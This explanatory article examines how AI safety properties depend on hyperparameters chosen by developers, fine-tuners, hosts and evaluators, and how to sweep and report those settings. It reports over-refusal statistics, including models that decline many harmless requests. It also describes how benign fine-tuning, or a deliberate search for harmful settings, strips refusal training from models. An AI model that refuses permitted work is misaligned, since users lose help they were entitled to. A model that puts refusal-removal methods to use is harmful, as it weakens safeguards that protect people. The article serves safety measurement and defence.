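# AI safety properties that hold only within a narrow range of hyperparameters

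## Which settings a safety claim depends on, and who controls them

Developers make AI systems safer largely by training them. Every training method has hyperparameters, which are numbers someone has to choose, such as how fast the system learns or how heavily to penalise bad behaviour. A safety property holds only within a narrow range of hyperparameters when a system has it at some values and loses it at others nearby.

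In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) took Llama-2-7B-Chat, a language model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and trained it further on about 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. Afterwards the model failed to refuse 83 of 520 harmful requests (15.96%). They then repeated the extra training while keeping a running average of the model's weights, which holds the model closer to where it started. When they updated the average at every training step, the failures fell to 14 (2.70%). Updating it at every fifth step instead removed most of this benefit, leaving 63 failures (12.12%).

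Some safety properties hold only when hyperparameters are carefully tuned. Whether we can justifiably expect such a property to hold in use, beyond the cases tested, depends largely on which hyperparameters need careful tuning and who sets their values.

### Basic terms

A language model computes its answers using millions or billions of internal numbers called weights. A training run is one execution of a program that works through examples and adjusts the weights slightly at each step. A hyperparameter, or setting, is a number or option chosen by a person or a search procedure rather than learned by the model. Three common settings are the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment; the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each adjustment; and the number of epochs, which is the number of passes through the data.

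Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices. Rerunning training with a different seed changes them while keeping every other setting the same.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts to get more reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this to language models. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its score serves as the reward.

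Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new data, usually to adapt it to a particular task or style. Refusal training uses fine-tuning, RLHF or both to teach a language model to decline harmful requests.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests or attacks that obtain the unsafe behaviour being tested for. A judge, which may be a person, another language model or a plain text search, decides whether each answer is unsafe. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) uses a text search that counts an answer as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a fixed list, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and as a successful attack otherwise.

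The safe range is the set of settings at which a stated safety measure stays within a stated limit. The usable range is the part of the safe range in which the system is also useful enough for its purpose. Kim and colleagues' experiment can illustrate both, because they also varied how much earlier weights influenced the running average.

| Strength of the average | Attack success rate | Usefulness (out of 10) |
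|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.19% | 4.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.70% | 4.33 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 3.29 |

Suppose a company will accept an attack success rate of at most 5% and needs a usefulness score of at least 4. Then the settings 0.25 and 0.4 are both in the safe range, but only 0.25 is in the usable range. Three points are too few to show where either range ends.

### Four groups of settings

| Group | Examples | Who chooses |
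|---|---|---|
| Developer's training | Learning rate, penalty weight, stopping point | The developer, before release |
| Later fine-tuning | Learning rate, batch size, number of epochs | Whoever adapts the model after release |
| Deployment | Sampling temperature, compression, prompt format | Whoever hosts the model, and often the user |
| Evaluation | Attack effort, number of runs, judge | Whoever tests the model |

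Developers can test their own training settings before anyone else has access to the model, and they do not always find that safety depends on a narrow range. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,200 harmful requests paired with safe responses, using 108 combinations of learning rate, epochs and batch size. For 60 of these combinations, they also measured over-refusal, the tendency to decline harmless requests, and they report that the model "performed consistently well" across those 60. However, the 60 combinations exclude the two highest learning rates, so the result for safety and over-refusal together covers a tenfold range of learning rates, compared with a fiftyfold range in the full search.

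After release, other people may fine-tune the model with their own settings. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this can weaken a model's safety even when nobody intends harm. At the officially recommended learning rate and batch size, one epoch on Alpaca, a harmless set of instructions, raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's share of seriously harmful answers from 0.3% to 16.1%. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

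How much a fine-tuner controls depends on how the developer releases the model. Someone who downloads the weights controls every setting. Customers who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service in 2023 could set only the number of epochs, as Qi and colleagues noted. By June 2025, customers could also choose the batch size and seed, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025). When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through the service, the model became less harmful, whereas the open models in the same study became more harmful. They infer that OpenAI had built safeguards into the service, which would mean that the company still controlled some of the settings that affect safety.

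Fine-tuners usually choose the settings that give the best performance on their task, as Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. That procedure doesn't steer them towards the safe range.

Deployment settings change a model's behaviour without retraining it. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Compression stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, and the prompt format is the template around the user's request, including any standing instructions. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four models 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each temperature. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests drew different kinds of response (refusal, partial answer or full compliance) at different combinations of temperature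 and seed. Fraser and colleagues conclude that testers should assess safety at every generation setting available to users.

The evaluator's settings change the reported result without changing the model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates are invalid because the rates measure different things. Some testers try each attack once, while others try it many times and count the best attempt. If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is about 63%.

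Safety results also depend on the choice of judge and test questions. When Larsen had two language models judge answers from the same Llama model, the share of requests with inconsistent responses was 32% under one judge and 27.3% under the other. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on school mathematics and found it safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another.

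### A narrow recipe and a fragile finished model

When a safety property holds only at certain settings, the consequences depend on which group those settings belong to.

Suppose first that the narrow range lies in the developer's own training recipe, which works at one penalty weight but fails at half or double that value. Once the developer has found a value that works and trained the model, the model's weights are fixed, and the other possible values no longer affect them. The finished model may be perfectly safe, but tests of it are weaker evidence about the recipe than about the model itself. The next training run may use a larger model, newer data or a different seed, and the value that worked last time may fall outside the safe range. A developer with a narrow recipe therefore has to test each new model and cannot rely on the method's past results.

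Methods that work only within a narrow range of settings also need precise reporting. Kim and colleagues say in their experimental setup that the strength of their running average is fixed at 0.1, but their comparison of strengths lists the same headline result, 2.70%, beside a value of 0.25. The discrepancy would hardly matter if the method worked across a wide range of strengths, but it doesn't, so anyone who wants to reproduce the result has to work out which value produced it.

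If other people control the settings that must stay within the narrow range, a model can pass every test before release and leave the safe range afterwards, even if the developer made no mistake in training or testing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a severe case in which fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate of two safety-trained models from 0% to 59.6% for one and 85.7% for the other. The models lost much less of their other abilities, so an ordinary check of whether the fine-tuning had gone well could easily miss the change.

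To explain this kind of fragility, Kim and colleagues build on earlier work that described a "safety basin". They propose that a model stays safe as long as its weights remain within a certain region around their starting point, and that this region is smaller than the one in which the model stays useful. When they tested this by adding random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared at a certain noise level while usefulness was declining only slowly. If they are right, a high learning rate is dangerous because it moves the weights out of the safe region. The experiments fit this explanation, but they cover small models from a few families.

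A training method that works across a wide range of settings can still produce fragile models. For example, refusal training may work at a hundred different combinations of the developer's settings, yet every resulting model may lose its refusals when a customer fine-tunes it. Detecting this requires a second search, over the fine-tuning settings that customers might plausibly use. If the model's weights are downloadable, the developer cannot limit those settings.

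Whoever does the later fine-tuning controls the running average in the opening example, so it protects the model only if that person adopts it and sets it well. A careful company might do both, but someone who wants to remove the refusals will leave it out.

### Faulty measures and ordinary variation

Two other problems can look like a narrow safe range.

A measure may not capture safety at all. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately absurd example of a tester who defines unsafe behaviour as any answer containing the word "hibiscus". The definition is precise, and a developer could tune a model to satisfy it, but the result would not be evidence of safety at any setting.

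Real measures fail in less obvious ways. The list of refusal phrases that Kim and colleagues used includes the word "illegal", so a working set of instructions for a burglary would count as safe if it mentioned that burglary is illegal. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the opposite error. After they fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions, some of the models answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. For one model, the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to nearly 49%, apparently largely because the model had stopped making sense. Someone who plotted that rate against the fine-tuning settings might see a sharp rise and mistake it for the end of the safe range. More careful tuning does not fix this kind of problem, so the tester has to read some of the answers and, if necessary, change the measure.

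The other problem is variation between seeds. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, one version complied with 73% of harmful requests and another with 82%. A single model's answers also varied between repeated tests, which changed its results. A researcher who trained one model at each of two learning rates and got these two figures could easily credit the learning rate with a difference that chance alone can produce.

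The gap in the opening example could also come partly from the choice of seed. Results for updating the average at every step and at every fifth step differed by 9.4 percentage points, about as much as the widest gap between seeds that Fraser and colleagues saw, and Kim and colleagues report only one figure for each setting. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and test questions. Updating at every tenth step gave 12.69%, close to the figure for every fifth step, and a very weak average also did poorly. It would be surprising if luck alone produced that pattern, but only repeated runs with different seeds could show how much of the gap comes from the setting.

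## Measuring how wide the safe range is

A single safety test covers one combination of settings. To find out how far the settings can move before safety fails, a tester needs a sweep, which is a systematic trial of many settings that records the result for each. The steps are:

1. State the safety property as a measured quantity with a limit, such as an attack success rate of at most 5% on a fixed set of 500 harmful requests, with one attempt at each.
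2. List the settings that could vary in practice, including any that customers or hosts will choose.
3. Fix plausible lower and upper bounds for each setting.
4. Test settings throughout the region between those bounds.
5. Repeat the run at each setting with several seeds.
6. Report the result at every setting.

The first three steps have to come before any results. Someone who chooses the limit or the bounds afterwards can make a fragile method look robust by leaving out the settings where it failed. Reporting only the best setting has a similar effect, and the best of many noisy results also tends to look better than it is.

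### Defining the safe and usable ranges

Let h stand for one combination of settings and H for the set of all plausible combinations. L(h) is the measured harm at h, and t is the most harm the tester will accept. In symbols, the safe range is

S = {h in H : L(h) ≤ t}

If Q(h) is the measured usefulness and q is the lowest acceptable value (the usefulness floor), the usable range is

U = {h in H : L(h) ≤ t and Q(h) ≥ q}

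Many usable ranges have both a lower and an upper limit, because a change that makes a model safer eventually makes it less useful. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one model on three sets of 2,400 examples. The first set contained only safety examples, which teach the model to refuse. The second contained only over-refusal examples, which look harmful but aren't, and which teach the model to help. The third was an equal mix of the two.

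| Training examples | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Over-refusal only | 27.4% | 18.1% |

With limits of 5% on unsafe answers and 30% on needless refusals, only the even mixture is usable.

Either edge of the safe range can be gradual. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a fine-tuning method that assigns a weight to safety. Raising the weight above 10 added little safety, while accuracy on the user's task kept falling. *SPQR* (2025) measured how well several kinds of safety training survived harmless fine-tuning at learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and found a smooth decline.

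When harm changes smoothly, the width of the safe range depends heavily on how much harm the limit allows. Li and colleagues also trained models on seven different amounts of safety data, from 600 to 1,800 examples, and the share of unsafe answers fell steadily from 2.75% to 0.70%. All seven amounts pass at a limit of 3%, five at 1%, and three at 0.8%.

### A worked example

Suppose a company lets customers fine-tune its model on harmless data and wants the attack success rate to stay at or below 5%. It tests every combination of four learning rates and three batch sizes, using five seeds for each. The invented results below show the average attack success rate over the five runs, with the highest in brackets.

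| Learning rate | Batch size 16 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2% (3%) | 1% (2%) | 1% (1%) |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4% (5%) | 2% (4%) | 1% (2%) |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9% (14%) | 4% (7%) | 2% (4%) |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 31% (38%) | 16% (22%) | 6% (9%) |

The company recommends a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 256. No run at that setting exceeded 2%, so the company can truthfully say that the model is safe there. If a setting passes only when all five runs stay within the limit, the company can also say that the model is safe at 7 of the 12 settings. The first statement is enough for customers who will copy the recommended setting exactly. Customers who choose their own settings need the second statement and the table, which shows that the failures occur at high learning rates and small batches.

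The number of settings that pass also depends on the pass rule. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64, the average was within the limit, but one run reached 7%. If the company judged settings by their averages, 8 of the 12 would pass.

Now suppose the model barely learns the customer's task at the lowest learning rate, whatever the batch size. Those three settings are safe but not useful, which leaves a usable range of 4 settings out of 12.

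### Choosing bounds and seeds

Plausible bounds can come from published recipes, default values in training software or the limits a fine-tuning service imposes. Even sensible bounds may exclude part of the safe range. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns about sweeps that may have missed the best performance. In Li and colleagues' search over learning rate, epochs and batch size, the best balance of safety and over-refusal came at the lowest learning rate they tried, so the search cannot show how far the good region extends below that rate.

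In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) checked whether the bounds on their hyperparameters were wide enough. They used recorded data to train systems to control simulated robots and play video games, and counted how often a trial had at least one setting close to a bound. This was hardly more common among the best 10% of trials than among all trials (a median difference of 0.1 percentage points), which suggests that the bounds were wide enough. A safety tester can apply the same check to failures. If failures cluster near a bound, the unsafe region probably continues beyond it.

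The same study can help testers divide a limited number of runs between settings and seeds. In 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset, results varied more between settings than between seeds. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. The study measured task performance, and safety scores may vary differently. If they follow the same pattern, a tester should spread the first runs over many settings and then add seeds near the edges of the safe range, where chance can determine whether a setting passes.

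Researchers often run extra seeds only for the settings they prefer. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) used one seed for its main sweeps and two more for selected candidates. This is reasonable for choosing a model but doesn't locate the edge of the safe range, because a rejected setting might have passed with another seed.

### Summarising a sweep in one number

The width of the safe range is the highest passing value of a setting divided by the lowest. In the worked example, the passing learning rates at a batch size of 256 run from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁵, so the width is 10. At the two smaller batch sizes, the width is only about 3. Width is easy to understand, but it describes one setting at a time and doesn't show how close the chosen value is to the edge of the range.

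The share of plausible settings that pass covers all the settings at once. In the example, it is 7 out of 12, or 58%. This number depends on the bounds, so it can change even when the model stays the same. If the company added a higher learning rate at which every batch size failed, the share would fall to 47%. Adding a lower one at which every batch size passed would instead raise it to 67%.

Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rates*, used this kind of measure to compare four algorithms that teach simulated robots to reach goals. They tried 64 combinations of two settings, with five seeds each. On one maze task, the best success rate was 84% for QRL and 74% for GCIVL. But 59% of the combinations reached at least 90% of the algorithm's own best rate for QRL, compared with 3% for GCIVL. GCIVL therefore needed far more careful tuning, which a reader could not tell from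 the best results alone.

The threshold was relative to each algorithm's best result, which can be misleading. On another task, a quarter of the settings for an algorithm called CRL came within 80% of its best success rate, but that rate was only 19%. Safety claims therefore need an absolute limit, since a method that is unsafe at every setting could otherwise appear to have a wide safe range.

A third number is the worst result among the settings that a claim covers. If the company said that any learning rate up to 1 × 10⁻⁵ was safe at any of the three batch sizes, the worst result would be 14%, and the claim would be false. This measure suits cases where someone else chooses the settings, but it needs to exclude settings that leave the model too damaged to be useful. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the fine-tuning settings that made open models most harmful,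 and counted only results in which the model lost at most 10% of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, the search sometimes selected broken models. One model's score fell from 59% to 18%, so its harmful answers might have been of little practical use.

### Keeping one setting across several tasks

A developer who reuses a recipe needs to know how much is lost by keeping the same settings for a new task. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, define an algorithm's sensitivity as

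(average over tasks of the best score on each task) − (best average score of any single setting)

Suppose setting A scores 0.9 on one task and 0.3 on another, while setting B scores 0.5 and 0.8. Choosing the better setting for each task gives an average of 0.85. The best single setting is B, with an average of 0.65, so the sensitivity is 0.20.

Adkins and colleagues applied this measure to PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and six variants of it. Three of the variants rescaled the estimate of how much better an action was than expected. All three improved performance after tuning but also increased sensitivity, and in two of them sensitivity rose more than performance.

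The result depends on the choice of tasks. Adkins and colleagues point out that someone could make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding easy tasks on which every setting does well. For example, *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) found that performance stayed stable across most settings when balancing a simulated pendulum, but varied widely with a simulated running robot. Adkins and colleagues also left out settings at which more than 10% of training runs broke down, and averaged the remaining runs. A safety sweep should count those breakdowns as failures.

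Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, turned the same comparison into a ratio. They tried 100 settings for each of four training algorithms on nine tasks, then divided the score of the best single setting by the average score when each task was tuned separately. The algorithms kept between 41.5% and 65.5% of their tuned performance. NAdamW kept the most but scored poorly at 70% of its settings, while DiLoCo kept 61.4% and scored poorly at only 1%. A good shared setting can exist even when most settings fail, so this ratio can't replace measuring the share of settings that pass.

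Both methods average over tasks, which can hide unsafe behavior on one of them. A setting that gives no harmful answers on nine tasks and 40% harmful answers on the tenth averages 4%. A safety tester should instead check whether any single setting is within the safe range for every task, because such a setting may not exist. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), settings that taught a simulated car perpendicular and diagonal parking failed for parallel parking, which needed different learning rates, larger batches and longer training.

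### Failures that need two changes

In the worked example, a customer who starts from the recommended settings can either raise the learning rate to 1 × 10⁻⁵ or cut the batch size to 16 without exceeding the limit. If the customer makes both changes, the attack success rate reaches 14%. A tester who varied one setting at a time from the recommended values would never try that combination.

Testing every combination avoids this gap, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of settings. A grid with five values for each of k settings has 5ᵏ combinations, so the four settings that Adkins and colleagues tested gave 625. With five tasks and 200 runs of each combination per task, they needed 625,000 runs per algorithm and over 4.3 million in total. By their count, PPO has 24 settings. Testing just two values of each would require nearly 17 million combinations, not counting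 repeated runs.

Testers therefore have to leave some settings out. Adkins and colleagues offer a second measure that can help, which is the smallest number of settings that need tuning for each task to reach 95% of the fully tuned performance. For some PPO variants, tuning three of the four settings achieved nearly all the benefit, while for others every setting mattered. Omi and colleagues found that performance usually depended mainly on one to three settings, but that these often differed between robot-control tasks, so a setting that hardly mattered for one model may still matter for the next.

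### Random and guided search

Random search draws combinations of settings independently from the plausible region. The share of draws that pass is an unbiased estimate of the share of the region that passes, however many settings there are. The estimate depends on how the tester draws the values. If learning rates are spread evenly between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, about 91% of them lie above 10⁻⁵. Töpperwien and colleagues spread theirs evenly over powers of ten, so a draw is as likely to fall between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ as between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

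Random search easily misses small unsafe regions. If 1% of the plausible region is unsafe, 60 random draws have a 55% chance of missing it.

Guided search uses earlier results to decide what to try next, so it usually finds a good setting faster. But the share of its trials that pass is a poor measure of the width of the safe range, because the search keeps returning to promising areas. If 35 of 40 guided trials are safe, the search may have found one safe area and stayed there.

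A tester can also guide a search towards harm, as Hossain and colleagues did. One confirmed failure disproves a claim that every setting in a region is safe. Finding no failure is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed part of the region. *HyperSHAP* (2025) describes a way to look for such gaps by comparing a search method's results with the best known results and identifying the settings it failed to exploit.

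### What zero failures can show

A model that produces no failures in a test may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is close to 3/n when n is larger than about 30.

Three hundred clean trials are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 1% at the setting tested, and they give no direct information about any other setting. Kim and colleagues recorded a failure rate of 0% on 520 harmful requests, which is consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.6%. Both figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble the requests the model will meet in use. Three hundred rewordings of the same ten requests would be much weaker evidence.

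Setting limits that hold for several settings at once takes more trials at each setting. If a tester calculates a separate 95% limit for each of 12 settings, the chance that at least one limit is wrong could be as high as 60%. To be 95% confident in all 12 limits together, the tester has to replace 3/n with about 5.5/n. Ruling out failure rates above 1% then takes about 550 clean trials at each setting, instead of 300.

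The same reasoning applies to the settings. If 60 settings drawn at random from the plausible region all pass, and the test judges each one correctly, the tester can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of that region is unsafe.

It also applies to training runs, though there are usually far fewer of them. Each passing setting in the worked example had five clean runs. The 3/n approximation is too rough for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45%, so nearly half of all future runs at that setting could still fail. It takes 29 clean runs to show that fewer than one run in ten would fail.

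## Choosing the safety penalty in constrained reinforcement learning

In constrained reinforcement learning, a system learns to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a separate measure of harm below a limit. For example, a robot might earn reward for reaching a target, with harm measured by how many times it touches a hazard. The usual approach multiplies the harm measure by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. The robot learns to accept collisions if the weight is too small, and to avoid hazards by hardly moving if the weight is too large.

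Some developers train language models in a similar way, but the sweeps that show how the weight affects safety come mostly from simulated robots.

### The constrained problem

A policy is the rule a system uses to pick an action in each situation. Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the possible situations, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, a reward and a cost for each step, and a limit on the total cost.

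Let J_R be the total reward a policy can expect in one attempt at the task, known as its return, and let J_C be its expected total cost. If d is the cost limit, the problem is to

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a price. It combines return and cost in a single quantity,

L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier and cannot be negative. A policy that exceeds the limit by 10 units loses 10λ from its score.

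To see why this represents the original problem, suppose that an opponent chooses λ to make L as small as possible for each policy. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can drive L towards minus infinity by raising λ without bound. Otherwise, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves L equal to J_R. The policy with the best worst case is therefore the one with the highest return among those that respect the limit.

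If a person fixes λ in advance, the term λd is the same for every policy, so training maximises J_R − λJ_C. The limit d then has no effect on what the system learns, and whether the system stays within that limit depends on how well the person chose λ.

### An example with three policies

Suppose a robot can learn only three policies, and the cost limit is 25.

| Policy | Return | Cost | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
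|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 100 | 60 | 70 | 40 | −80 |
| Careful | 80 | 25 | 67.5 | 55 | 5 |
| Idle | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The careful policy is the right one. It scores higher than the reckless policy when 80 − 25λ > 100 − 60λ, so λ must be above about 0.57. It scores higher than the idle policy when 80 − 25λ > 30, so λ must be below 2. Every value above about 0.57 is safe, but above 2 the robot does almost nothing, so the usable range is about 0.57 to 2.

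Suppose someone doubles all the rewards, perhaps by changing the units. The careful policy is still the best one within the limit, but the usable range of λ moves to between about 1.14 and 4. At λ = 1, which was well inside the old range, the reckless policy now scores 140 and the careful one 135. That setting has become unsafe even though the task and its hazards have not changed.

The width of the range depends on how much better the careful policy is than a blend of the other two. With the original rewards, if the careful policy's return were 60 instead of 80, it would score highest only for λ between 1.14 and 1.2. If its return were below about 59, it would not score highest for any λ. A developer can't know the width in advance, because the returns and costs of the available policies become known only through training.

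### Adjusting the multiplier automatically

Most methods adjust λ during training. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so an algorithm that lowers L in small steps changes λ by

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is the multiplier's learning rate. The penalty rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

This removes the need to guess λ, but someone must choose η and a starting value for λ. In the three-policy example, suppose λ starts at 0 and the robot immediately switches to whichever policy scores best.

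| η | Policies the robot uses |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | Reckless for 17 rounds, then careful |
| 0.01 | Reckless for 2 rounds, then careful |
| 0.1 | Reckless, idle, then careful |
| 0.3 | Reckless, idle, idle, repeating forever |

At the highest rate, λ jumps from 0 to 10.5, falls to 3, returns to 0, and the cycle repeats. The robot never finds the careful policy. Its average cost over the cycle is 20, within the limit, even though the robot is reckless in every third round.

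Real training is harder because a policy changes gradually, so its cost responds to λ only after a delay, a familiar problem in control theory. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that the standard update to λ is a form of integral control, in which the correction is proportional to the running sum of past errors.

Suppose the cost falls over five updates from 60 to 50, 40, 30 and 25. The excess over the limit shrinks from 35 to zero, but its running sum grows from 35 to 80. The penalty is therefore highest just when the violation has disappeared, and it keeps pushing the cost down. It weakens only while the cost is below the limit. When it is weak enough for the robot to pursue reward again, the cost climbs and rises past the limit. In one of Stooke and colleagues' runs, cost and multiplier rose and fell a quarter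 of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

For a simplified version of the problem, the dynamics have the same form as a weight on a spring:

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0

Here x stands for the policy's parameters, g for the excess cost and α for the multiplier's learning rate. The last term pulls the parameters back towards the limit, and A acts as friction. With too little friction, the parameters swing past the limit repeatedly.

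The PID method (proportional, integral, derivative) adds friction by calculating the multiplier from three quantities:

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × running sum of excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The proportional term disappears as soon as the cost returns to the limit, so it doesn't prolong the correction. It adds a term to A that can increase the friction but never reduce it. The derivative term raises the penalty when the cost is climbing, even if it is still below the limit.

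Stooke and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to reach targets among hazards. With integral control alone, a higher K_I reduced the oscillations but also the return, because the penalty swung between extremes and interrupted learning. On a task with a four-legged robot, adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation at values of K_I above 10⁻⁴, and returns stayed fairly high up to about 10⁻¹. The usable range of K_I was therefore about a thousandfold, far wider than that of λ in the example.

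They also corrected for reward units by rescaling the cost's influence on each training step so that reward and cost have equal influence at λ = 1. When they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10, learning was nearly identical with the correction but differed dramatically without it.

### How the best multiplier varies between tasks

Correcting for reward units does not make one multiplier suitable for every task. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used the same kind of correction and still found that the best λ depended heavily on the task and the cost limit. In four of their eight simulated tasks, a robot moves around hazards, and in the other four it runs as fast as it can without exceeding a speed limit.

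For each task, policies were trained at 25 fixed values of the penalty weight λ between 0.1 and 10, with ten seeds per value. Average return and cost were measured over the last 5% of training. Cost fell as λ rose on every task, but the curves had different shapes, so the value of λ at which cost crossed a given limit differed between tasks.

The effect of a stricter limit on return also varied by task. With the standard automatic update, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 left the return almost unchanged on a circling task (41.8 and 42.4) but cut it from 22.8 to 6.6 on a task called PointGoal. A developer could add a large safety margin on the circling task with almost no loss of return, but the same margin on PointGoal would remove most of the robot's usefulness.

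Spoor and colleagues then compared three ways of setting the multiplier: fixing it at the value where the measured cost curve crossed the limit, using the standard update, and using the PID update. They tested each at two cost limits per task, again with ten seeds. None was consistently best. The average final cost exceeded the limit in 7 of the 16 cases with the fixed value, 4 with the standard update and 7 with PID.

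Many of these misses were small, and some were to be expected. A multiplier chosen to put the expected cost exactly at the limit leaves no margin, so chance will often push the result over it. Others were serious. On PointGoal with a limit of 10, the PID update produced an average cost of 27.5. It also earned more than three times the return of the standard update, so a comparison by return alone would have favored it.

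The fixed penalty value was also sometimes too strict. On a task with a four-legged runner and a cost limit of 25, it produced an average cost of 0.5 but an average return of −2,602, whereas the PID update kept the cost within the limit and achieved a return of 3,332.

The comparison is weaker evidence about PID control in general, because it used only one combination of settings, a proportional gain of 10⁻⁴ with no derivative term. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 in their main sweeps. Even allowing for differences in how the two implementations scale costs, Spoor and colleagues may have tested a PID controller with very little damping. In that case, the result shows how easily a method designed to reduce tuning can fail if its own settings are poor.

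### Sweeps of the update's own settings

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, tested four starting values and four learning rates for the multiplier on a navigation task and a running task. They compared the standard update with their own method, constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO).

With the standard update, a high starting value often produced an overly cautious policy, and a low one could lead to long periods of constraint violation or to oscillating costs. The learning rate also affected stability. CSPO reached similar final returns and costs from starting values between 0.001 and 0.05, a fiftyfold range. At 0.1, twice the top of that range, it stayed too cautious and earned lower returns.

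The range can be much narrower when the limit is zero. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, trained teams of simulated robots that were not allowed any collisions. A collision count can't be negative, so when d = 0, J_C − d can't be either, and the standard update can raise λ but never lower it. As λ grows, each training step gets larger, which eventually destabilises learning.

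The researchers tried three learning rates for the multiplier on one task, using a version of the constraint based on the worst moment of each attempt. At 0.1, the policy was unsafe. At 0.2 and 0.3, training was unstable and the robots performed the task much worse than with the researchers' own method. A rate between 0.1 and 0.2 may work, but finding it would take a finer search.

An automatic update can also be so slow that the developer is in effect still choosing a fixed penalty by hand. The published software for one multi-robot method used a multiplier learning rate of 10⁻⁷, so low that λ hardly moved from its starting value. When Zhang and colleagues started λ at 1, the robots performed well but often broke the constraint. When they started it at 5, the robots were safer but performed poorly.

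In both studies, the researchers compared an older method with their own and had more reason to find good settings for their own. The older method did fail at the settings they tested, but a more determined search might have found settings that worked better.

### Whether newer methods remove the tuning

A new method removes the need to tune the safety penalty if one choice of its own settings works on every task that matters. Otherwise, users must tune those settings instead, which can still be an improvement if the settings have a wider usable range.

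| Method | Settings that someone still chooses |
|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | λ |
| Standard update | Starting λ, learning rate η |
| PID | K_P, K_I, K_D |
| CSPO | Starting λ, η, correction strength α |
| Def-MARL | Safety margin, upper bound on task cost |
| ADRC | Two control gains, speed of tightening |

CSPO adds a penalty that applies only while the cost is over the limit. The penalty is weaker where small changes to the policy have a large effect on cost, which reduces overshooting. The setting α controls the penalty's strength, and α = 0 gives the standard update.

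Belouadah and colleagues report average final costs below the limit of 25 on all nine tasks, whereas the standard update exceeded it on four. But they used α = 0.85 for the running tasks and 0.3 for the navigation tasks, and they acknowledge that the best value depends on the task. They also tried a rule that sets α from the size of the current violation. It controlled cost about as well as a fixed value, but did not consistently earn more reward than a well-tuned one. The rule may still be good enough for someone who can't tune α for each task.

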